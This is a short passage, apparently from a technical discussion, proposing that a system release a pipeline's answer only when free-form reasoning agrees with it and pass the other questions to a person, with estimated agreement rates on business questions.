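For important questions, the system could also run both designs, release the pipeline's answer only when free-form reasoning agrees with it, and pass the other questions to a person. The released answer would still follow from the written steps, because the free-form result decides only whether to release it. Both designs would be right on between 74% and 84% of the business questions in the table, depending on how much their errors overlap. People would have to handle most of the other questions, and the system would release some wrong answers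 where both designs made the same mistake.
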